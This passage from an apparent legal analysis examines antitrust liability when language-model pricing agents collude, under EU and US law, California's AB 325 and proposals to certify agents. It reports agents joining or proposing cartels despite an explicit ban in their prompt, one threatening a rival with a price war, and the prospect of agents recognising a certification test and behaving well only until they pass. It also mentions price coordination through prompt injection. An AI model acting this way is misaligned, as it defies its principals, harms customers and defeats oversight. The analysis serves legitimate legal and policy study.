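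The European rule on employees is at least as strict. Knapp (2018), in *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct of a Third Party under EU Competition Law*, traces it to *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), in which the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can fine a firm without showing any action "or even knowledge" by its principal managers. The Commission need only show that a person authorised to act for the firm took part. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*, this applies even if the employee disobeyed senior management.

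Under EU competition law, a firm can be liable for an anticompetitive agreement that its employee had no mandate to make. In 2009, the Slovak competition authority found that three banks had together closed the accounts of Akcenta, a foreign-exchange business that was reducing their profits. One of the banks, Slovenská sporiteľňa, challenged its fine of about €3.2 million, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the bank's employee had needed a mandate to make the deal. The Court's *An agreement intended to exclude a competitor* (2013) explains that he did not need one, because people rarely go to such meetings with a mandate to commit an infringement.

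The retailer's ban also fails as public distancing. It was in the system prompt, which only the retailer and its agent could see, so the rivals saw the agent agree without seeing the ban.

Still, the formula in *Musique Diffusion française* refers to a person, and courts developed it for people who can refuse an order, resign or report wrongdoing. A court that hesitated to treat a program as such a person would have to try another analogy.

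### If the agent is like an outside contractor

A Latvian food supplier, Pārtikas kompānija, paid an outside contractor to help it prepare a bid for a public contract. The contractor also used Pārtikas's figures, without telling it, to work on two competitors' bids, which ended up 5 percent apart, according to the law firm Noerr. The Latvian competition authority fined the bidders. Lexgo's *Court of Justice rules on companies' liability for anti-competitive practices* recounts that an administrative court annulled Pārtikas's fine because the company hadn't known what the contractor was doing. The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice as *VM Remonts* (2016).

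The Court ruled that a contractor who sells services independently is a separate undertaking, so its acts do not automatically become the client's. The client is liable for a concerted practice only if one of three conditions holds:

- the contractor was in fact acting under the client's direction or control;
- the client knew what its competitors and the contractor were aiming at, and meant to contribute to it;
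- the client could reasonably have foreseen their anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the Court in the case, had proposed a much harsher rule. He would have held the client liable unless it proved that the contractor had gone beyond its task, that the client had taken precautions when hiring and supervising it, and that the client had reacted properly on learning of the collusion. Under the Court's rule, the authority carries the burden of proof.

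The kettle retailer has a weak case for being treated like Pārtikas, because its agent doesn't meet Knapp's criteria for a truly independent contractor. Such a contractor is a separate legal person, bears its own financial risk and acts in its own name. The agent has no legal personality, loses nothing if the kettles don't sell, and signs its e-mails for the shop.

A contractor who works for more than one firm can still count as part of one of them. In *Voestalpine* (2015), an Italian sales representative worked for two members of a steel cartel. The EU's General Court treated him as part of one producer's undertaking because that producer bore the risk and gave him strict instructions. By that reasoning, a model that also serves a retailer's competitors can still be acting as part of that retailer.

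The retailer's only decent reply is that the agent's disobedience proves nobody controlled it. In *Voestalpine*, the court also considered whether the representative was free to determine his own business strategy, and a language-model agent that decides by itself to join a cartel seems free in that sense. But an employee who disobeys is still an employee, and the retailer chose the agent's goal, could rewrite its instructions at any time and could have closed its e-mail account. That is probably enough for direction or control, in which case the other two conditions need not be met.

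Suppose the retailer did not run the agent itself but paid a pricing company to pick the model, write the prompt and handle the correspondence, in return for a share of the profits or losses. The pricing company might count as independent. If it does, and the retailer did not know about the agreed price floor, the retailer's liability depends on what it could have foreseen.

### What the experiments make foreseeable

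Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, thinks the third condition makes no sense for contractors. The Court took it from *Anic*, where the firm had attended meetings with the other cartel members and could predict their behaviour from what it saw there. A client that attends no meetings has no such basis for prediction. He considers it "pure speculation" to claim that the client should have foreseen a contractor's collusion, and concludes that the condition can never apply.

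That may be right for human consultants, but a firm can learn more about an agent before using it. It can test the agent a hundred times, which a client cannot do with a consultant. Researchers have also published results for named models, while a public record of a consultant's past cartels is unlikely to exist. Anyone considering Claude Opus 5 after July 2026 could have read that it had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its vending-machine games.

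A firm also cannot assume that only an aggressive prompt is risky. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Google Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make, for ten rounds. The agents took five rounds to specialise partially when the prompt was full of phrases about dominating the market and undercutting the competitor. But they divided the products completely after two rounds when given a bland prompt about efficient production, which a careful firm would be more likely to write. The experiment is small, and the agents exchanged no messages, so it cannot show how often a neutral prompt leads to an agreement.

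It is harder to say how precise the foresight must be. Knowing that some agents sometimes collude is much less specific than what the firm in *Anic* knew about the people it had met. If such general knowledge were enough, every user of a pricing agent could foresee every cartel, and the condition would become the automatic liability that the Court rejected. Evidence of how the particular model behaves when given a similar task and similar access to rivals seems a more sensible minimum.

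A clean test record helps a firm only if it is long. Opus 5.5 joined no cartels in its four games, but a model that colluded in half of its games would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of completing four without colluding. To rule out a collusion rate above one in twenty with 95 percent confidence, a firm would need 59 clean games in a row. Opus 5.5 also rejected collusion some thirty times in its private notes, which is further evidence beyond the game count, although a simulation may not predict what the same model does with real customers.

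A firm gains little protection by avoiding tests that might prove it had been warned, because the condition covers what it *could* reasonably have foreseen. The condition also requires that the firm accepted the risk. A firm that found a problem and then stopped its supplier from corresponding with rivals foresaw the risk but did not accept it. A firm that responded only by adding a line to the contract would have more trouble showing that it had not accepted the risk.

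### If the agent is a tool

In the third analogy, the firm is the only actor and the program is its tool. If a shop's label printer puts the wrong price on a kettle, nobody asks whether the printer had authority. *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, treats computer programs the same way. It says that a program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways that nobody expected.

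The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which cover cooperation between competitors, reach a similar result. According to Dechert's *New EU Guidelines*, a company that uses an algorithm to set its prices keeps "direction or control" over it and is liable for it as it would be for its personnel. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, concludes that firms cannot avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm determined their prices. The first condition in *VM Remonts* also uses the phrase "direction or control". The Commission thus assumes that a firm controls its algorithm, whereas an authority would have to prove that a firm controls its contractor.

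American authorities have taken the same position on older software. Jain and Kiran note that in March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court that hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. They date from June 2023, when pricing algorithms usually just adjusted prices and few firms had one that could write to a competitor. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article in *European Papers*, separates two scenarios that the guidelines treat alike. In the first, the Predictable Agent, humans control the algorithm and the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. In the second, the Digital Eye, the algorithm acts autonomously. An agent that ignores a ban and negotiates a price floor is closer to the Digital Eye, which weakens the claim that its user kept control.

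Even so, the tool analogy seems the best of the three for the kettle case. It does not require a court to call a program a person or an independent business. It also matches contract law, which already treats an automated order as the act of the business that runs the software. On this analogy, the ban in the prompt is a setting that failed, and the retailer bears the consequences, as it would if its label printer had failed.

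The analogy is weakest when someone else has taken control of the tool. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at the firm Linklaters, warn that rivals' prices could be coordinated through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or other digital content. If an outsider had planted a line in a wholesaler's catalogue that made all three agents charge $22, the retailer would have a good argument that this was not its own act, just as a crash caused by a thief driving its van would not be. Treating the agent as an employee might lead to a harsher result, since the society in *Hydrolevel* was liable for men who could have been serving another company's interests.

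### Infringement, fine and damages

Attribution settles whether the retailer took part in the agreement. What follows depends on what the authority or the customers ask for.

| Consequence | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of infringement | Civil case, no criminal intent needed | No intent or negligence needed |
| Punishment | Criminal case, intent needed | Fine, intent or negligence needed |
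| Customers' damages | Three times the overcharge | The overcharge, with interest |

Under any of the three analogies, a retailer that ran its own agent would very probably have infringed both systems' rules, and an authority could order it to abandon the price floor.

The choice of analogy starts to matter when prosecutors seek punishment. American prosecutors must prove intent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), six years after the Hilton decision. This is no obstacle with an employee, whose state of mind counts as the company's. With a tool, prosecutors would have to show that a person had the intent, such as a manager who knew of the floor and let it continue. Nobody at the retailer knew, so a criminal conviction looks unlikely unless a court finds that the agent itself intended to fix prices.

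The agent's private notes could then become important evidence. In the vending-machine games, Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act. If a purchasing manager had written that in a diary, prosecutors would read it to the jury. If the law treats the agent as an employee, they could try to do the same with its notes. If the law treats it as a tool, the notes only help to explain what it did, until someone at the firm reads them and they become evidence of what that person knew.

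In the EU, negligence is enough for a fine, which can reach 10 percent of the firm's annual turnover. The Court of Justice asks whether the firm could have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive. A human cartel member can hardly claim to have been unaware. With an agent, the conduct of the people who set it up also matters. Here they let an agent with a profit goal write to anyone, relied on one sentence to keep it within the law, and read none of its e-mails for three months. After the experiments of 2025 and 2026, an authority could easily call that negligent.

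The infringement would stand, but the case for a fine would be weak, if the retailer had instead blocked its rivals' addresses, tested the agent and checked its outgoing mail every week, and the three agents had agreed on prices within two days in the comments on a wholesaler's order form.

Damages depend on how much more the customers paid. If the retailer sold 10,000 kettles at $22 that would otherwise have cost $20, the overcharge is $20,000, which American law triples to $60,000. Each member of a cartel is also liable for the harm done by all of them. If the other two shops each sold as many kettles, customers of all three could recover the full $180,000 from the retailer, which could not claim a share back from the others under federal law. The retailer may have gained only $10,000 from the agreement, if it made $70,000 under the price floor and would otherwise have made $60,000 by selling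 12,000 kettles at $20. In the EU, the total for all three shops would be $60,000 plus interest, and a shop that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the other two.

The retailer's best defence to these claims is to dispute the size of the overcharge rather than attribution. Courts compare the price customers paid with the price they would have paid without the agreement, and agents that cannot message each other often charge high prices too. If the three agents would have reached $21.50 by watching one another, the overcharge shrinks from $2 to 50 cents a kettle. An economist could estimate the price without the agreement by running copies of the agents with their e-mail switched off.

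### What compliance work can change

A firm's precautions can still prevent an agreement, and if they fail, they can help the firm argue for a lighter punishment. They do not undo the agreement or compensate the people who bought kettles at $22.

In the United States, Department of Justice guidance allows prosecutors to consider a company's antitrust compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. Since late 2024, the guidance has also covered how the company manages the risks of AI and pricing software. The European Commission does not reduce a firm's fine for having a compliance programme. A firm in the EU has to use evidence of its programme earlier, when liability is decided, to show that it was not negligent or, if an independent contractor ran the agent, that it had not accepted the risk.

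Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to examine closely a firm's governance and oversight, and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. They recommend building antitrust rules into the system from the start, keeping humans in charge, monitoring prompts and training data, and conducting audits. The Ninth Circuit's phrase about obvious risks suggests a way to judge whether a firm has done enough. A written ban on collusion might have seemed adequate when nobody had seen an agent propose a cartel. Every published experiment in which agents ignore such a ban makes the risk more obvious and raises the standard firms must meet.

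Wathelet's test, though rejected, is still a useful guide to the evidence a firm would want, because it covers the limits of the agent's task, the firm's precautions and its reaction on learning of misconduct. Firms most easily overlook the reaction. A retailer that discovers the e-mails and only corrects the prompt leaves its rivals believing that the price floor still applies. It should tell them in writing that it rejects the floor, and it should set its price independently. It should also consider going to the authority before they do, since leniency programmes give the largest benefit to the first member that confesses.

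### Whether this goes too far

A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, now worries that the doctrine covering language-model agents "may reach too far". Nine years earlier, he had predicted that the law would be unable to deal with algorithms that learned to collude. His example of overreach is an experiment in which two pricing agents were told only to maximise profit and had no means of communicating.

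The problem in that experiment concerns what counts as an agreement, not attribution. The rules on employees, contractors and tools make a firm liable for an agreement or concerted practice that an authority has already proved, but they don't turn high prices into an agreement. If a court found a conspiracy between agents that had only watched each other's prices, its mistake would be in how it understood agreement, and an attribution rule more lenient to firms would be a poor way to correct it.

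The worry is stronger when agents exchange messages, because in the EU a firm can be liable for leaving a rival's proposal unanswered. If whatever its agent reads counts as the firm's knowledge, a small shop could be investigated over an e-mail that no human there had opened. A rival might even send such messages to get the shop investigated. A court could avoid this by requiring some sign that the agent had used the message, such as a price that moved the way the rival had proposed.

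American damages can also be out of proportion to the firm's fault. The kettle retailer gained $10,000, had forbidden the conduct and could owe $180,000. Congress chose treble damages partly because cartels are secret and most are never caught, so those that are caught must pay enough to deter the rest. Deterrence depends on someone weighing the profit against the risk before joining. Nobody at the retailer did so before the agent agreed, but somebody did decide how much to spend on supervision, and a large award would influence that decision.

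The alternatives look worse. If a ban in the prompt were a complete defence, every firm would write one, and the customers in the kettle case would have overpaid by $60,000 with nobody to compensate them. A defence based on ignorance would reward firms for not monitoring their agents, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Hydrolevel*, and here that would mean not reading their e-mails. Unlike its customers, a firm that uses an agent also gets the profit and can switch the agent off. It is fairest to make allowances in the punishment, where fault already matters in both systems. Strict liability for damages is harder on a small shop that bought a standard product and could change little about it except the prompt. Such a shop would have good reason to ask whether the company that built the agent should pay part of the damages.

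## Managers, model developers and proposed changes to the law

In the United States, a person who fixes prices faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the cartel's gain or twice its victims' loss if that is more. An agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so prosecutors would have to charge a firm or a person and prove criminal intent.

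### A language model writes to a manager

Asil and Wollmann describe a hypothetical case involving two competing firms, A and B. A's manager hands pricing over to a language model that can change prices and send e-mail. The model writes to B's pricing manager that it will raise its prices if B raises its own by 20 percent, and B's manager agrees. A's manager may not know about the agreement.

They had no such agent to observe, so in July 2023 they questioned ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. They told it to maximise a company's profits, to assume that it could send e-mails, and to name one strategy for a market with two sellers. It chose a "Collusive Pricing Strategy". It also accepted a rival manager's proposal of a 20 percent price rise, but the prompt had told it to assume that both firms would benefit. In another session, it suggested that the firms negotiate without breaking antitrust law.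 These exchanges show that the model could choose or accept a cartel when somebody raised the subject. The vending-machine games are better evidence that an agent might write to a rival unprompted.

Asil and Wollmann find agreement in the words the two sides exchanged and in their shared purpose, since both firms can earn more by coordinating than by competing.

On intent, they cite the Supreme Court's 1978 *Gypsum* decision. Makers of gypsum board had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The trial judge told the jury to presume intent if the calls had affected prices, and the Supreme Court rejected that instruction because prosecutors have to prove the defendant's state of mind. If the conduct had anticompetitive effects, prosecutors can do this by showing that the defendant knew its probable consequences. They don't have to show that the defendant wanted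 to raise prices or break the law, but recklessness and negligence are not enough.

Asil and Wollmann find this knowledge in ChatGPT's answers, which included statements that collusion raises prices, harms consumers and is illegal in most jurisdictions. An economics textbook contains the same statements, so a court would want to know whether the model drew on them when it made the deal. Claude Opus 5's private notes about the Sherman Act come closer to showing this, because it wrote them while deciding what to propose to its rivals.

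They would hold both firms criminally liable, along with B's manager, who answered the e-mail and could go to prison. A's manager, who gave the model an e-mail account, would be liable only if he had the necessary intent and joined the conspiracy.

B's manager could argue that he conspired with nobody. Federal courts accept a similar defence from people whose only partner was an undercover government agent. Prosecutors would answer that he made his deal with firm A, whatever A used to write its e-mails. That answer is persuasive in a civil case, but in a criminal case it raises the question of whether A had any intent of its own.

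### Two agents and no manager

Suppose B also uses an agent, as the shops did in the kettle case, where nobody read the e-mails. Asil and Wollmann had assumed that B's manager had criminal intent. Without that intent, a conviction depends on whether a firm can have criminal intent when no person there does. Asil and Wollmann offer three arguments that it can, but none quite works when both firms use agents.

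One argument relies on *Hilton*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a hotel company's conviction although a jury had acquitted the hotel's manager. But the hotel's buyer had knowingly threatened a supplier. *Hilton* therefore shows that a company can be convicted even if no employee is, but it doesn't show that this is possible when no employee knew anything. The decision also predates *Gypsum*.

Another argument comes from a banking case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). As Asil and Wollmann describe it, a clerk processed several cheques for one customer that totalled more than $10,000. The employee who knew that the bank had to report such sums did not know about the cheques. The court allowed the jury to add up what the employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Some other appeals courts have been less receptive to this reasoning.

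At the kettle retailer, one employee might know that the agent sets prices, a second that it can e-mail wholesalers and a third that cartels are illegal. Their combined knowledge still doesn't include the agreement to charge $22, which appears only in the agent's records. The argument therefore works only if a court already accepts that those records count as knowledge.

The last argument is an analogy between the model and a psychopath. Criminal law convicts psychopaths who know that an act is wrong even if they feel nothing about it. The analogy is a fair answer to the objection that a program has no conscience, but it does not show that a program knows things in the sense the law requires, as a psychopath undoubtedly does.

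A court could instead adopt a rule like the one Asil and Wollmann cite from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and benefits from it. Until a court or legislature makes a change like this, replacing B's manager with a second agent probably removes the only person in the case who could go to prison, even though customers pay the same price.

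### The manager who reads the log

Suppose the kettle retailer's pricing manager opens the e-mails after six weeks, sees the agreement and leaves the price at $22. From that day, a person knows that the shop is keeping to a cartel price and knows how this affects customers, which is the knowledge *Gypsum* requires.

Prosecutors would also have to show that the manager joined the agreement, since merely knowing about other people's conspiracy is not a crime under Section 1. A manager who controls the price is in a worse position than a bystander, because he could end the shop's part in the agreement but carries it out every day. If the other two shops charge $22 and customers buy the cheapest kettle, a seller acting alone would try $21.99, which would weaken a defence that $22 was simply a profitable price. An instruction to the agent to "keep this going" would be much stronger evidence than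 the unchanged price.

A manager who saw only a report that the margin on each kettle had risen from $5 to $7 might have been careless not to ask why. Carelessness is not enough for criminal liability, but deliberate ignorance can be. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects a cartel and switches off the e-mail archive is therefore at risk. One who never thought to look is probably safe from prosecution, though his firm still faces the civil claims.

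### The companies that built the agent

A small shop that has to pay damages may want the company behind its agent to pay part of them. That company could be the model developer, which trained the language model, or a vendor that turned the model into a pricing agent and sold it.

In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that Article 101 covers a company that helps a cartel, even if it sells nothing in the cartel's market. The Court upheld fines totalling €348,000 on a Swiss consultancy that had served cartels among makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. The consultancy organised meetings, collected and distributed sales figures, and offered to mediate when members disagreed.

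The company is liable only if it meant to contribute to the cartel's common aims through its own conduct. It must also have known what the members were planning or doing, or have been able to foresee it and been prepared to take the risk.

Published test results help establish what a developer knew. After the July vending-machine games, Anthropic could foresee that an Opus 5 agent with access to rivals might join a cartel somewhere. But the results don't show that Anthropic meant to help three particular shops sell kettles for $22. A developer that charges by the amount of text processed earns about the same whether the shops compete or collude, whereas AC-Treuhand's clients paid it to run their cartels. A developer that received complaints naming the shops would know more, but an authority would still have to prove that the developer meant to contribute to the cartel.

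A vendor's role can be much closer to AC-Treuhand's. One vendor might run the agents of all three kettle shops, store their e-mails and take a share of the shops' profits. If its staff saw the $22 agreement and left the agents running, they would know what the agents were doing, and the profit share would give the vendor a reason to want the agreement to continue. If nobody at the vendor read the e-mails, test results could still make the agreement foreseeable, but there would be little evidence that the vendor intended to contribute to it.

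Under American law, liability depends on what the vendor and its clients agreed. According to Hovenkamp, a vendor that collects sellers' data and sends back a summary is running an information exchange, which is often lawful. If it asks each client to commit to its recommended price, it becomes the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the clients never speak to one another. The kettle shops made no such commitment to the vendor, so an authority would have to rely on the agents' messages.

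When there are no messages, an economic test may help show whether firms agreed to adopt the same vendor's pricing algorithm. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes work by the economist Joseph Harrington on such agreements. If firms have an agreement, the algorithm's prices should rise as more of them adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms. The test is harder to interpret when agents can message one another, because each new client gives them another rival to make a deal with. Prices could then rise with adoption even if the firms had chosen the vendor independently.

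Even a developer or vendor that had joined the cartel might not have to reimburse the shop. American federal law gives cartel members no right to reimbursement from one another, so the shop would need a promise of compensation in its contract, which a small customer can rarely negotiate. In the EU, the shop could claim partial reimbursement from the vendor if the vendor met the *AC-Treuhand* test.

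### Rivals that use the same model in California

California has amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to deal with shared pricing software. The amendment, Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), took effect in January 2026. A letter to fuel companies from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2025) quotes its main provisions. AB 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it prohibits coercing another person to adopt a price that the algorithm recommends.

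Three kettle shops whose agents run on the same language model could fit this definition, because the model reads rivals' prices and e-mails before it sets a price. As PYMNTS explains, the definition does not distinguish between public and private data. But the law doesn't cover a proprietary tool that a company develops and uses only internally. A shop that wrote its own prompt and connected the model to its own sales records could argue that its agent is such a tool, even though the model inside it is not. A shop that bought the same finished agent as its rivals would find this much harder to argue.

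Sharing a model is lawful unless there is also a conspiracy or coercion. If the agents agreed on $22 by e-mail, the Cartwright Act already prohibited the agreement, whichever models they ran on. If they reached $22 without messages or coercion, AB 325 does not prohibit that price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that AB 325 may in practice not extend the law to any new violations.

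AB 325's part on coercion could matter more. In the vending-machine games, Claude Opus 4.8 threatened a rival with a price war unless it restored its prices. If the rival ignores such a threat, there is no agreement for Section 1 of the Sherman Act to prohibit. AB 325 does not require an agreement when a firm coerces another into setting the recommended price, so it might apply if the rival gives in without promising anything. But Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out that the law does not define "coerce", and the law firm thinks it is less likely to affect companies that merely use a pricing algorithm.

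An early draft in the California Legislature (2025) would have covered more uses of a shared model. It would have banned any pricing algorithm trained with competitors' non-public data, without requiring proof of a conspiracy. The ban could have applied if a developer trained a model on one shop's sales records and another shop then used the model to set prices.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help customers who see matching prices but can't get the agents' messages until a court orders the shops to hand them over. A companion law raises the penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

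In one of the first cases under AB 325, drivers have accused Marathon, Circle K and other companies of colluding through Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing program (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). The drivers allege that the program added up to 22 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline (Insurance Journal, 2026). They sued in a federal court, which would normally apply federal rules about what a complaint must contain, so they may not benefit from AB 325's easier standard for complaints.

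### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before making market decisions. The researchers had pairs of small DeepSeek-R1 models play Fish and colleagues' pricing game, with 20 runs of 300 rounds per setting. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

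| What the researchers did | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told them to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Had another model fine them | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Steered their internal activity towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |

When told not to collude, the agents charged customers more and earned less. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. In the most successful setting, the researchers changed the numbers inside the model while it was writing. Changing them in the opposite direction raised the profit index to 0.78. Yet a model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. The researchers conclude that a certifier should judge agents by their prices and profits rather than by their explanations. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiment shows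 that prices can change while the reasoning looks the same, but only after researchers have interfered with the model.

In the proposed test, agents would face copies of themselves as well as rivals that the certifier knows to be competitive or collusive. To pass, they would have to charge close to the competitive price. The certifier would keep the test scenarios off the public internet and replace them often. Adding a system prompt or training the model further would void the certificate.

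Certification would fill the gap in the law on tacit collusion. According to the position paper itself, prosecutors could readily pursue firms whose chatbots agreed by e-mail to raise prices. Certification could still prevent agreements between agents that can message each other, but a test of prices and profits would miss some of them. An agent that always undercut its own price floors, as GPT-5.6 Sol once did, could drive prices down to the competitive level and pass the test, even though it had made an illegal agreement each time. The certifier would therefore also have to read the messages and count the proposals that agents made and accepted.

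One objection is the cost of testing. Bichler and colleagues warn that auditing the model and the prompt is not enough, because prices also depend on how a firm deploys its agent. Suppose a vendor offers one agent with four prompts, two formats for past prices, and a message channel that is open or closed. That makes 16 versions. Ruling out a collusion rate above one in twenty takes 59 games without collusion for each version, or 944 games in total. This is affordable for a simple pricing game, but much less so for a simulation of a year in business. A certificate that covered many uses would spread the cost but provide less information about each use.

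Others object that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than managers, who may lawfully watch a rival's price and follow it. The position paper replies that the law tolerates this among people only because tacit collusion is hard for them to sustain or for authorities to prove, and that agents remove that difficulty. Judge Stephen Breyer, in an opinion that Harrington quotes, gave a somewhat different reason, which is that a remedy is almost impossible to design because a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Certification partly addresses this problem, since a regulator can retest a program after the vendor changes it.

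Critics also say that monitoring agents after deployment and punishing violations would be enough. The position paper replies that tacit collusion leaves no violation to observe. That is a good reason to certify agents that don't exchange messages, but a poor reason to certify those that do, because their messages are the evidence. If the aim is only to stop written agreements, keeping the messages may achieve much of it for less money than certification.

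An agent could also recognise the test and behave well until it passes, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The position paper suggests checking the model's internals for signs that it has recognised a test, and steering it to act as if it were deployed. A certifier would need access to those internals, so developers that sell access to their models without releasing them would have to cooperate.

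### Prohibiting the pricing rule

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making certain properties of a pricing algorithm unlawful. He defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices above the competitive level. Cartel law targets communication instead, because courts cannot observe managers' reasons for matching a price. An authority can, however, examine a program by reading its code or by giving it different market histories and recording its prices.

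He illustrates such a scheme with two sellers that can each charge a low or a high price. Each earns 2 a round if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. A program could charge the high price after any round in which the two prices matched, and the low price after any round in which they differed. If both sellers use this rule and start with the high price, they will keep charging it.

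With these numbers, the threat is slightly too weak, because a cheat earns 6 and then 2, the same total as two rounds at 4, but gets more of it sooner. A two-round punishment would deter any seller that values the next round's profit at least about 62 percent as much as this round's. A legal rule would therefore have to consider how strong a reaction is and how long it lasts, since a program that briefly matches a price cut may not be able to sustain a cartel. Competing sellers also match part of a rival's cut, so banning every such reaction would deter ordinary competition.

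A language model has no short pricing rule that an authority could read, so the authority would have to rely on tests like Tran and Yu's forced price cuts. Harrington's prohibition would probably have allowed eight of their nine prompt-based agents, including one that charged more than the monopoly price but did not punish price cuts. That agent would have failed certification because of its price. A legislature could choose Harrington's rule to stop agents from punishing price cuts, but it would need something closer to certification to stop high prices.

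Neither reform is essential for the law to cover agents that agree in writing, because Harrington's gap exists only where there is no communication. But if a firm blocks its agent's messages to comply with current law, prices may still stay high in a way that only such a reform would cover.

### Registers of agents and compulsory message logs

An authority that sees three shops charging $22 may not know which of them uses an agent, who built it or which model it runs on. If firms recorded the vendor, exact model version and dates of use in a register, the authority would know whom to ask. It could also see when rivals had switched to the same vendor, which would make Harrington's test of adoption and prices easier to apply.

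A register entry does not prove that firms agreed on prices, since they may buy the same agent for innocent reasons. Filing an entry should be little burden for a large retailer, but a small shop that uses a standard online service might not know which model the service runs on, so the vendor would be better placed to file. A firm could evade the duty by running a freely available model on its own computer and not registering it.

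Compulsory message logs would do more about written agreements, because without them a firm could destroy the proof by deleting its agent's e-mails. The log would need to include the messages the agent sent and received, the time of each, and the prices that followed. Even if only one shop in a cartel kept a complete log, it would contain the messages the other shops had sent it, so a firm that deleted its own copy could not be sure it had destroyed the evidence.

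Such a log would contain trade secrets and customers' personal data as well as evidence of any cartel, so firms could reasonably object to giving all of it to an authority. They could instead keep the log themselves for a fixed period and release the messages between rivals when an authority asks for them. A requirement to store only messages to known competitors would cost less, but agents could avoid it by writing to each other in the comments on a wholesaler's order form.

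If the law only required firms to keep logs, the kettle retailer's manager could leave the e-mails unopened and still not know about the $22 agreement. A duty to review messages to and from rivals would give someone at the firm a reason to find the agreement, and that person could then no longer claim not to have known about it.
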